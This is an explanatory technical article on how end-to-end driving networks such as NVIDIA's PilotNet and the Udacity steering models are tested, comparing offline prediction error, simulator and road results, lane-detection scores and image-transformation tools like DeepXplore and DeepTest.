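# Testing end-to-end driving networks: altered images, highway data, simulation and road evidence

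## What an end-to-end driving network is and how it can be tested

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns sensor input, usually camera images, directly into a steering command or a planned path. It learns entirely from recordings of driving, without being programmed to look for lane markings or other cars. Researchers have tested such networks on recorded drives, on altered and generated pictures, in simulators and on physical cars. Recorded drives are the cheapest of these to use, so it matters a great deal how well accuracy on a recording predicts safe driving.

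The other way to build a driving system is modular. One part detects lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, another tracks the car's position on a map, and a controller uses this information to steer and brake. An engineer can score the perception part alone by comparing the objects it detects with hand-labelled ones. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, call this piecewise scoring extremely fruitful but add that it does not carry over to end-to-end networks. An end-to-end network takes in an image and outputs a steering command, without producing a separate list of detected objects to check.

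### NVIDIA's PilotNet

End-to-end driving networks date back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a very small network that steered a vehicle on public roads. A later project called DAVE drove a radio-controlled car through an alley full of junk, where it crashed about every 20 metres. Most later work refers back to a successor to DAVE from the chip maker NVIDIA, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They argued that engineers pick intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee that the whole system drives best. The network's name, PilotNet, dates from the following year.

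Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a person drove, and a connection to the car's data bus recorded the steering. The engineers stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because the radius is infinite when the car goes straight and no network can output infinity. The value 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left turns (negative) and right turns (positive). By the end of March 2016 they had collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, and sampled these at ten frames per second because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. They also raised the share of curves so that the network would not become biased towards driving straight.

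Each image enters the network as one brightness channel and two colour channels. The first of nine layers rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. The first three convolutional layers move 5 by 5 filters two positions at a time, which shrinks the image, and the last two move 3 by 3 filters one position at a time. Three fully connected layers then combine the result into a single number, 1/r. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output and the human driver's command for the same image.

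Footage of good driving contains almost no examples of a car recovering after it starts to leave the road. Bojarski and colleagues expected that a network trained only on such footage would slowly drift off the road, so they added images of the road as seen from a car that was off-centre or pointing the wrong way. The left and right cameras provided two of the off-centre views. For other shifts, and for all rotations, software warped the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The engineers labelled each image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. They chose the shifts and rotations at random, with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. The flat-ground assumption distorts cars, poles and buildings, but they report that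 this did little harm to training.

On the road, the network uses only the centre camera. It steered most of the time on NVIDIA's own test drives, but in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) still thought it needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention. The same paper contains a partial substitute for scoring perception separately. The researchers computed which regions of an image most influenced the steering, then moved only those regions sideways in a sample of 200 images. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole picture, and far less when they moved only the background. This is decent evidence about which pixels the network uses (lane lines, parked cars, the grass at the edge of the road), but it doesn't show whether the network steers correctly.

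### The Udacity data and models

Much of the later testing research relies on a public set of images and networks from a challenge that the online-education company Udacity ran in 2016. Entrants had to predict the steering angle from the images alone, according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019). *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the data, which consists of 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images taken from two separate dashboard videos at 20 frames per second. That is roughly 28 minutes of driving for training and less than five minutes for testing. All of the test footage shows sunny weather.

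The steering labels run from −1 to +1, and there is some doubt about their unit. Ul Haq and colleagues take a value of 1 to mean 25 degrees, following an earlier study by Tian and colleagues, and say they found no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else. Any steering error in degrees calculated from these labels depends on that conversion.

They ran three of the public models on the test images. The table gives the results. MAE is the average size of the error, and RMSE is a variant that gives more weight to large errors.

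| Model | Design | MAE | MAE in degrees (if 1 = 25°) | RMSE as measured | RMSE as Udacity reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Convolutional network on the motion between frames, lower half of the image only | 0.034 | 0.85 | 0.049 | none given |
| Chauffeur | Convolutional network on cropped images, plus a memory of the previous 100 frames | 0.055 | 1.4 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Komanda | Convolutional network over space and time on full images, plus a memory | 0.039 | 1.0 | 0.058 | 0.048 |

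Ul Haq and colleagues tried to follow Udacity's settings, but their error for Chauffeur was more than 50% higher than the published figure. They attribute the difference to unrecorded versions of Python and other software. The Chauffeur networks tested in two different papers may therefore behave somewhat differently.

### Offline and online tests

The figures in the table come from an offline test, also called an open-loop test. The researcher plays a recording to the network and compares its output with the recorded action, frame by frame. If the network steers hard left on frame 100, frame 101 still shows the road from where the human driver steered. In an online, or closed-loop, test, the network's output moves the ego vehicle (the vehicle under its control), and the next image shows the road from the vehicle's new position.

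Offline tests measure prediction error, the difference between the network's output and the recorded or expert action. Write θᵢ for the driver's steering angle on frame i, θ̂ᵢ for the network's, and n for the number of frames. The two usual averages are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it has the same unit as the angle. Squaring gives large errors more weight. Four errors of 1 degree give an MAE of 1 and an MSE of 1, while a single error of 4 degrees among three perfect frames gives the same MAE but an MSE of 4. MAE and MSE both ignore the sign of each error and the order of the errors.

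Online tests measure what happens to the car. Ul Haq and colleagues connected the three Udacity models to a commercial driving simulator and recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. Online testing is slower, taking up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario on their desktop computer, and testing a physical car this way is expensive and often dangerous. Offline tests need only a file of labelled images, and researchers already run them after training a network.

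NVIDIA's engineers also built an intermediate test, a simulator that took recorded video and warped each frame to show the road from where the car would have been if the network had been steering. The network's command then moved the simulated car, which changed the next frame. When the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. The loop is closed for the car's own position, but the other road users are recorded and cannot react to it.

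### Deciding what counts as an error

A test also needs a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure, which software engineers call a test oracle. Steering lacks a good one. Offline tests usually compare the output with the human driver's angle, which is only one of several acceptable answers. Ul Haq and colleagues report that in the Udacity test video, angles above about 3 degrees correspond to real curves, while smaller fluctuations are the driver's natural behaviour and occur even on straight road. The average errors of all three models are well below 3 degrees, so when one model beats another by a few tenths of a degree, part of the gain may come from better imitating one person's small corrections. The NVIDIA team had a related problem with its simulator because its drivers did not always keep to the middle of the lane, and the engineers had to mark the true centre by hand for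 every frame.

Altered images make the difficulty worse because nobody drove through the scenes they show. Studies that use them therefore rely on metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. One such rule is that adding fog should leave the steering nearly the same.

An online test has a more natural oracle, because leaving the lane or hitting something is plainly a failure, but someone still has to choose the limits. Ul Haq and colleagues accepted a simulated drive if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. To set a matching limit for offline tests, they calculated the steering error that would carry a car one metre sideways at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's braking reaction time. The result was about 2.5 degrees, or 0.1 on Udacity's scale. That conversion depends heavily on speed.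 At 108 km/h, a car pointing 2.5 degrees off course moves a metre sideways in under 0.8 seconds, so an average error that is acceptable on a slow road could be far too large on a highway.

### Compounding error

In an offline test, a mistake on one frame has no effect on the next. When the network drives, a small mistake moves the car, so the next image is slightly unlike those in the training data. The network is more likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar image, which moves the car further. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates this with a program that steers a car in a video game from screenshots. The program's error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, so it seemed sound by the usual standards of machine learning, but it quickly drove off the road.

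Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a drive consists of T decisions, that a wrong one costs at most 1, and that the network chooses wrongly with probability ε on the scenes a human driver meets. If mistakes had no consequences for later scenes, one would expect about Tε of them. In a real drive the bound is weaker. With J for the total expected cost of a drive, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem as

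J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

and note that there are problems in which the extra cost really does grow with the square of T.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for why the number of lost steps can grow with the square of the number of decisions, T. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the network is completely lost from then on, it loses all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this number by the chance of a first mistake at t, then summing over t, gives roughly εT²/2 when ε is small. With ε at one in a thousand and 100 decisions, that is about 5 lost steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. Over 200 decisions it is about 19, nearly four times as many for a drive twice as long.

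"Completely lost" is a strong assumption, and it is often false on an ordinary road, where a car half a metre off-centre can steer back. Ross and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. If an expert taking over after any single mistake could recover at an extra cost of at most u, the network's extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, as long as u does not grow with T. But ε is now the error rate on the scenes that the network's own driving produces, and a recording of a human driver does not contain those scenes.

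They tested a remedy called DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A simple linear controller steered from a shrunken screen image. When it trained only on a human player's laps, extra laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. Bagnell puts the failures at three or four per lap. With DAgger, the controller drives, the human supplies the correct steering for the situations it gets into, and the controller trains again with those examples added to the data. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. The experiment separates the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of the situations it covers, although a linear controller in a video game is very different from a car on a highway. PilotNet's shifted and rotated views address the same gap with less human effort, because the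 corrections are computed.

Later theory gives a less pessimistic result under certain conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that training on recordings alone can reduce the growth from quadratic to linear, or remove the dependence on length altogether if the total reward at stake is fixed. The proof applies to networks trained with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. The linear result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and the main analysis assumes that one of the networks under consideration matches the expert exactly. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse.

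This offers little reassurance about PilotNet, which was trained with squared error on data from human drivers, who are not that consistent. Foster and colleagues think that instabilities probably do arise in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain them. For continuous actions such as steering, errors may grow even faster than quadratically in the worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) includes a proof in which the gap between two trajectories grows geometrically with time. None of these results gives the rate at which errors grow for a particular network on a particular road, so that rate has to be measured.

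### A worked example of drift

Prediction error can mislead even when errors don't compound. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second along the centre of a straight lane. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, so there is 0.9 metres of room on each side. If the network's errors keep the car pointing a constant 0.5 degrees to the right of the lane's direction, the car moves sideways at 30 × sin 0.5°, or about 0.26 metres per second, and reaches the line after about 3.4 seconds.

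Now suppose the error is still 0.5 degrees but switches sides every tenth of a second. The car moves 2.6 centimetres to the right, then 2.6 centimetres back, and never drifts any further. Both drives have an MAE of 0.5 degrees and an MSE of 0.25 square degrees, so an offline test gives the two networks the same score, even though the one whose error stays on one side is about to leave its lane.

The example treats the mistake as an error in the direction the car points. A constant error in the angle of the front wheels would instead bend the car's path, and the sideways distance would grow with the square of time. The example also assumes a straight road, no crosswind and a car that responds to steering at once. Perfect alternation is unrealistic too. If the sign of the error were random at each tenth of a second, the errors would cancel only in part, and the car would typically be about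 15 centimetres off after the same 3.4 seconds. The largest omission is that neither network reacts to the car's position. A network that had learned to recover, which is the aim of PilotNet's training, would steer back when the view shifted, while one that had not might do worse than calculated.

Codevilla and colleagues likewise distinguish errors that are unrelated from one moment to the next, which may cause only a slight oscillation around the right path, from a steady bias to one side, which ends in a crash. Ul Haq and colleagues found an example in their simulator. In one scenario, the network's prediction error stayed below 1 degree on every image of the offline test, within their 2.5-degree limit. When the same network drove that scenario, the small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

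## Tests on highway recordings and highway drives

Highways were an obvious first place to test neural networks that drive. *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Learning on Highway Driving* (Huval, Wang and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the orderly traffic and usually clear lane markings of highways with the complicated traffic and inconsistent markings of city streets. Carmakers were already selling systems that could keep a car in its highway lane and detect the vehicle in front. Highways also suit networks that can only follow a lane. Early versions of NVIDIA's PilotNet could not plan a route or start a turn, so on local roads a person had to take over at intersections.

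The drawback is that networks make few mistakes on easy roads, so a test must be long to count them. Some of the best-known highway results come from an hour or two of driving.

### A detector for lanes and cars

Huval and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, built a network that marks lanes and vehicles in camera images. It is not an end-to-end driving network because it doesn't steer, so they could score it against labelled recordings.

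The researchers drove a 2014 Infiniti Q50 around the San Francisco Bay Area for a few hours a day on 14 days between April and June. The car carried six cameras, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), a precise GPS receiver and its factory-fitted radar. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew boxes around the vehicles in one frame from every three seconds of video. The researchers matched the boxes to radar returns to get each vehicle's distance and relative speed. The resulting dataset had nearly 17,000 frames with 140,000 boxes.

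The researchers labelled lanes on a lidar map of the road, because lane markings stay in place and drawing them by hand on every frame would have been slow and error-prone. Lane paint reflects laser light strongly, so their software kept only the bright points near the ground, 1.4 to 2.2 metres to either side of the car, where the edges of its own lane should be. It fitted a line to each edge and copied the lines sideways, one lane width at a time, to guess the other lanes. A person then corrected the result, for instance where lanes merged or split. The map provided lane labels for more than 616,000 frames, at five per second. The labels continue behind vehicles that hide the paint, so the network had to learn to infer lanes from their surroundings.

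The detector builds on Overfeat, an earlier network that scans a whole image in one pass. Each of Overfeat's detectors responds to an object anywhere in a large window, so when two cars appear in the same window, the network tends to draw a box halfway between them, which the software counts as a third car. The network does this because it minimises its average error. Huval and colleagues divided the image into cells of 4 by 4 pixels and trained each cell to respond only if the central part of a vehicle covered it. A responding cell also outputs the vehicle's box and distance. For lanes, it outputs a short line segment, and a clustering step joins the segments. The network handled 44 frames a second on a desktop graphics card but only 2.5 on a mobile chip. It processed each frame without using earlier ones.

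The lane test used 22 clips from 11 drives, about 50 minutes in all. The researchers checked both edges of the car's own lane and the outer edges of the two neighbouring lanes, at distances from 15 to 80 metres ahead. A predicted point counted as correct if it lay within half a metre of the labelled one. They combined precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of real boundary points that the network finds) into the F1 score:

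F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 for the car's own lane was 100% up to 50 metres. Recall fell quickly beyond 65 metres, mainly because the image resolution was too low to show the width of a lane marking at that distance.

Half a metre is a generous tolerance for steering. If the network placed both edges of the lane 0.4 metres too far right, every point would count as correct, but a car following the middle of the detected lane would lose nearly half its room on the right. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 50 metres of perfectly detected lane in 1.7 seconds.

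The vehicle test used 13 clips from a single day, totalling 90 minutes. Overpasses and shadows caused the worst false detections. Huval and colleagues worried most about false detections close to the car, because a driver-assistance system might brake for them, as some production cars have done. The network commonly missed cars on the far side of the highway barrier, because its training examples showed only the rear of vehicles travelling the same way. Missing them hardly matters while there is a barrier, but a car standing sideways across the lane after a crash doesn't look like the training examples either.

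In the comparison with radar, Huval and colleagues counted every radar return as correct, which set the radar's precision at 100%. They did this because its precision was already close to 100%, and calibration errors between radar and camera caused some correct returns to miss their boxes. The comparison can therefore show how many vehicles each sensor missed, but not how often the radar reported one that wasn't there. They also mistakenly write that the radar's F1 score then equals its recall. With 100% precision, F1 is 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall, so a recall of 60% gives an F1 of 75%. If their graph plots recall, it understates the radar's F1 score.

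### One false detection in 10,000 frames

Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and reports a nonexistent car in one of every 10,000 frames. Although 99.99% of frames have no false detections, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it averages 3.6 false detections an hour. Few drivers would tolerate a car that braked for each one.

That calculation treats every false frame as a separate event, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A shadow under an overpass that causes one false detection will probably cause more in the next few frames. Suppose the errors come in one-second bursts of ten frames. At the same error rate of one frame in 10,000, a burst would occur about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. Each burst is more dangerous than a single false frame because it gives the car time to start braking. Bursts may also recur in the same place, so a commuter who passes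 the same overpass every morning could experience them far more often than average.

A simple filter can remove isolated errors by ignoring a vehicle until it has appeared in three consecutive frames. If errors were independent, the chance of three in a row starting at any given frame would be one in a trillion, or about one false alarm in 28 million hours. If the errors come in ten-frame bursts, every burst passes the filter, which then only delays the response to real vehicles by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at 30 metres per second. A system with the same score per frame could therefore brake without cause almost never or every few hours. Missed detections also matter more when they are consecutive. Missing a car for one frame does little harm, but missing it for 20 frames in a row leaves it undetected for two seconds.

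Huval and colleagues used no such filter and displayed the raw detections. Their vehicle test was also too short to measure an error rate this low. If they labelled the test clips at the same rate as the rest of the vehicle data, they scored about 1,800 frames, and an error that occurs once in 10,000 frames would most likely not have appeared.

Steering can tolerate isolated errors because the car takes time to respond. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes versions of PilotNet whose predicted path jiggled from one frame to the next. The test car smoothed out much of the movement and still drove reasonably well, although overall performance suffered. The team traced the jiggling to mislabelled training data.

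### PilotNet's "autonomy" percentage

PilotNet steered a car, so its engineers could count how often a person had to take over. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues first tested it in their replay simulator, the one that warps recorded video. They used about three hours of recordings, covering 100 miles of highways, local roads and residential streets in Monmouth County, New Jersey. They converted the simulator's count of interventions, one for each time the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, into a percentage they called autonomy:

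autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

The six seconds are the assumed time a person would need to take control, re-centre the car and switch the system back on. Ten interventions in 600 seconds would give 90%.

In road tests, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from the office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without any intervention.

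If each takeover lasted six seconds, 98% would mean 12 takeovers an hour, or one every five minutes. The percentage also doesn't measure how dangerous each takeover was. A car edging past the one-metre limit counts the same as a car swerving towards a truck. In the simulator, the reset also removes the consequences of the network's mistake.

By 2020 the group was using a better measure, the average distance between failures. Early PilotNet averaged about 10 km on the Garden State Parkway, and the best version of mid-2020 averaged about 500 km on highways. At 100 km/h, those distances correspond to autonomy scores of 98.3% and 99.97%, so a fiftyfold improvement would have raised the old percentage by less than two points. If takeovers come at a steady average of one every 10 km, a car has about a one-in-five chance of completing the 10-mile (16 km) drive without any.

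*Fast Recurrent Fully Convolutional Networks for Direct Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2017) uses the same formula to compare a new network with a modified version of NVIDIA's, on a test track at walking pace or slower. The new network's autonomy score was 85% and the modified NVIDIA network's was 82%, but the new network averaged 133 metres between failures and the NVIDIA one averaged 33. Part of the gap in distance comes from speed, because the networks also controlled the motor and the NVIDIA one drove more slowly. The reported scores don't match the paper's failure times, which give roughly 95% and 92%, but the two networks are much closer on either pair of scores than on distance.

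The 500 km figure excludes places where highways split or merge, which had given PilotNet trouble. PilotNet's input image was so coarse that the full moon would have been two pixels wide. An exit ramp ahead was barely visible, so the predicted path sometimes swerved just before one. Giving more pixels to the distant road increased the distance between failures by about 50% in the simulator. The group's graph of progress over the years also comes from the simulator. The main road evidence is a trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain, with one highway intervention in about 1,300 km. One event is too few to estimate the average distance between interventions precisely, and standard statistics would allow a true figure anywhere from 230 km to 50,000 km.

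### When better simulator scores meant worse driving

For several years, versions of PilotNet that did better in the replay simulator also did better on the road. In mid-2019, the real car's driving became less stable even though the simulated distance between failures was still rising. The first clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. Some recordings of lane changes had accidentally ended up in the test set, and the networks were following the human driver's path across the line.

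The cause was the warping, which assumes flat ground and so distorts lamp posts and other upright objects. The amount of distortion depends on how far the simulated car has moved from the recorded path. The engineers had used the same warping to make training images, so the networks had learned to steer in the direction that reduced the distortion. They could therefore keep the simulated car close to the human's path with little information from the road itself. This distortion is absent on a real road, so even a closed-loop test on real highway video can give a misleading score.

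To measure the effect, the group recorded the Garden State Parkway twice, with the driver keeping to the left of the lane the first time and to the right the second. A network that follows the road should drive in the same part of the lane on both recordings. With y_L and y_R for the network's average offset from the lane centre on the left and right recordings, ȳ for the mean of the two, and h_L and h_R for the driver's offsets, the score is

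score = ½ × |(y_L − ȳ)/h_L + (y_R − ȳ)/h_R| × 100%

If the driver kept a metre to each side and the network half a metre, the score would be 50%. Networks trained to copy the human path often scored above 50%. The group then trained on hand-marked lane centres instead. Drivers wander around the centre at random, so the distortion no longer reliably indicated the right answer. Scores fell below 5%, and Bojarski and colleagues report excellent driving on the road.

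Other developers have encountered the same shortcut when training networks in a simulator. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe it at comma.ai, the company behind the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot. To counter it, they added noise inside the network during training. The noise limits the information that the image-processing part can pass on to about 700 bits, which leaves less room for faint traces of the simulator.

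### Lane-detection scores and lane keeping

Much of the research on lane detection after Huval and colleagues used the data and scoring rules of a 2017 competition held by the company TuSimple. The competition's accuracy score is the share of sampled points on a lane line that lie within 20 pixels of the label. For the F1 score, a whole line counts as detected if more than 85% of its points pass. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, point out that nobody had justified either threshold. The rules also weight distant points the same as near ones, and errors in the next lane the same as errors in the car's own.

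They tested whether the scores predict lane keeping. They chose 100 one-second highway-speed clips from a public comma.ai dataset and labelled the lanes in 2,000 frames by hand. Then they connected four published lane detectors to openpilot's steering controller and let each one drive, warping the recorded frames to match the simulated car's position. They measured the car's greatest distance from the lane centre within the second. They also retrained the detectors on other clips from the same source. Separately, they placed a patch on the road with a pattern designed to mislead each detector.

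| Detector | F1 | Deviation (m) | F1 after retraining | Deviation after retraining (m) | Deviation with patch, before retraining (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (labels every pixel) | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| UltraFast (one point per image row) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| PolyLaneNet (fits a curve) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| LaneATT (adjusts straight lines) | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

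Before retraining, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.84, but their deviations differed by only 3 centimetres. PolyLaneNet kept its lane as well as the others despite having by far the lowest F1. On the patched road, it again had the lowest F1 but deviated the least.

Sato and Chen also conclude that pursuing higher competition scores may have made driving worse, but the correlations they cite don't support this. On unaltered roads, the correlations between score and deviation were all between −0.55 and −0.65, which means that the car stayed closer to the centre on clips where the detector scored higher. The retraining results point the same way, since PolyLaneNet and LaneATT gained the most in both F1 and lane keeping. However, retraining increased the deviation on patched roads for three of the four detectors. The scores seem to give some indication of which clips are hard for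 a given detector, but to be a poor guide to which detector will drive better.

A car drifting steadily at 0.2 metres per second would hardly stand out in the results of these one-second drives, though it would cross the lane line in less than five seconds. The four detectors process single frames, whereas openpilot's own detector also uses earlier ones. The TuSimple competition labelled only the last frame of each clip and set a limit of 200 milliseconds per frame, so it gave researchers little reason to build detectors that use earlier frames.

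To replace the full one-second test, Sato and Chen proposed a less demanding score that needs only one frame. The detector steers for a single step, the simulated car then follows the true lane centre, and the score is the largest resulting deviation divided by the number of steps. Its correlation with the full test was between 0.38 and 0.93 on unaltered roads and at least 0.93 on patched ones. *EPSM* (2025) instead scores errors partly by how dangerous they are. The sideways part of its score stays above 0.8 when the average error in the lane's position is small. With a larger error, the score can fall to zero if the detected lane runs into oncoming traffic, depending on the speed of the possible collision. Accounting for oncoming traffic would make little difference on a divided highway.

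### Lane keeping on today's roads

Lane keeping is now a standard feature of new cars, and road tests of it have become much larger. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 200 hours of driving in Florida and over 80 hours from openpilot users elsewhere, covering more than 60 car models. The recordings come from a dataset described in *OpenLKA* (2025) and include highways, rural roads and city roads.

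On fairly straight roads with clear markings and good visibility, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the lane centre. Most failures involved faded markings, low contrast between paint and road surface, or sharp curves. On a white road with white markings, one car went 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on that side, and the driver had to take over. Wang and colleagues note that the best lane detectors score above 97% on the TuSimple data.

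Some failures had nothing to do with detecting lanes. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 ended up 1.2 metres off-centre in a sharp left-hand bend, probably because limits on the strength or speed of its steering stopped it from turning quickly enough. No offline test of the camera system would have found that. At a merge, the same Hyundai model drifted 0.4 metres and then disengaged as the right-hand side of its lane changed, while a Ford Mach-E stayed centred where the road divided, perhaps because it followed the unchanged left line. Wang and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the failures and estimate that reliability typically degrades above 60.7 mph, which is slower than normal traffic on many US highways.

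The researchers selected the failures and then sampled a similar amount of normal driving for comparison, so the study doesn't give a failure rate per kilometre. The lane positions come from openpilot's own camera model and are probably least accurate where the markings are faint, which is where many of the failures occurred.

Researchers can create such conditions deliberately in simulators. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) does this for lane perception. It places openpilot and LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, in misleading scenes in the CARLA simulator and evaluates their driving decisions rather than the lanes they detect.

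Goff and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for end-to-end networks. They trained one network on recordings alone and two others in simulators built from real driving video, where a network's mistakes changed the images it received next. A second model, which had access to later frames of the recording, supplied the correct path for recovering from those mistakes. The offline test measured the average error of the planned path on 1,500 held-out one-minute recordings. The closed-loop tests, in a separate simulator, checked whether the car settled into a good lane position after starting slightly off it, and whether it could complete a lane change.

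| Training | Offline path error | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane-change tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Simulator that warps video | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Simulator that generates video | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The network with the lowest offline error was the only one that could not reliably keep its lane, so choosing by offline error would have selected the one that drove worst. The comparison includes only three networks, and the tests cover steering in simulated scenes without the complexity of real traffic, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

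comma.ai then released the two simulator-trained networks to a group of 500 openpilot users for about two months. The networks controlled the steering, and a conventional cruise control handled the speed. Over more than 40,000 trips each, users had the system switched on for 28% and 30% of their driving time, and for 48% and 52% of the distance. For both percentages to hold, the cars must have been going roughly two and a half times as fast with the system on as with it off, which suggests that people used it mostly on highways. Like PilotNet's autonomy percentage, these figures are shares of driving, and they don't distinguish a driver who switched the system off to take an exit from one who grabbed the wheel to avoid a crash.

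## Changing real images to find steering errors

A recording contains only the conditions in which somebody drove. The Udacity test video is sunny throughout, so a low prediction error on it gives no information about performance in fog. Driving until fog appears is slow. It is faster to darken or tilt the recorded images, or add rain to them, and check whether the network's steering changes. Testers call each original image a seed image. This is still offline testing, but there is no recorded steering to compare with because nobody drove through the altered scene.

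### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gave the same picture to several networks and compared their outputs, so nobody had to label the picture with the correct steering. If two networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one is probably wrong. For driving, the paper compared three variants of NVIDIA's PilotNet design, all trained on Udacity images.

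Their software starts from a seed image on which the networks agree and picks one network at random. It then changes the image in small steps to push that network's output away from the others', using the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the output. To keep the images plausible, the researchers allowed only three kinds of change: making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one rectangle, or adding small black patches that look like dirt on the lens.

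From 2,000 seed images, the software found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. In one case, a network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right towards the guardrail on a slightly darker copy of the same picture. The three networks had "accuracies" of 99.91% to 99.96% on unaltered images, but this measure is 1 minus the MSE, which makes any steering network look more accurate than it is. If a label of 1 means 25 degrees, a network that was wrong by 2.5 degrees on every frame would score 99%.

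Comparing networks cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make, and networks trained on the same video may well share some.

DeepXplore also introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates above a chosen threshold. With T for the set of test images, N for the set of neurons and t for the threshold,

coverage = (number of neurons n in N with output above t for at least one image in T) / (number of neurons in N)

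The formula printed in the paper has "for all images" where this one has "at least one". Read literally, the printed formula would count only the neurons that every image activates, but the definition in words and the software both use "at least one".

The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers measure how much of the code their tests run. That measure doesn't work for neural networks. Ten random images ran every line of the driving networks' code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues reasoned that an inactive neuron may represent a rule that no test has exercised, much as a program can have a bug in a branch that never runs. DeepXplore therefore also alters each image to try to activate a neuron that has been inactive so far.

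### DeepTest's nine transformations

DeepTest, which Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built soon afterwards, needs only one network at a time. They tried it on three entries from the Udacity challenge. Rambo, which came second, merges three convolutional networks and works on the differences between three consecutive images. Chauffeur, the network with a memory of earlier frames, came third. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. The researchers had to train it themselves because no trained version was public.

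The table lists the nine ways DeepTest alters an image. Here p is a pixel's value, (x, y) is its position, and a prime marks the new value or position.

| Transformation | Formula | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | p′ = p + β | β from 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | p′ = αp | α from 1.2 to 3 |
| Translation | x′ = x + a, y′ = y + b | a and b from 10 to 100 pixels |
| Scaling | x′ = sx, y′ = sy | s from 1.5 to 6 |
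| Horizontal shear | x′ = x + ky, y′ = y | k from −1 to −0.1 |
| Rotation | x′ = x cos q − y sin q, y′ = x sin q + y cos q | q from 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | p′ = a combination of the pixel and its neighbours, such as their average | four kinds of filter |
| Fog | several Photoshop filters combined | none given |
| Rain | several Photoshop filters combined | none given |

Some of these settings are severe. Pixel values normally stop at 255, so adding 100 turns everything above 155 pure white, and tripling the contrast does the same to everything above 85, which could make a white lane line on pale concrete disappear. The scaling formula enlarges the picture from its top-left corner. If the software crops the result back to the original size, the mildest setting discards more than half of the image, and the strongest leaves one thirty-sixth, which is probably sky.

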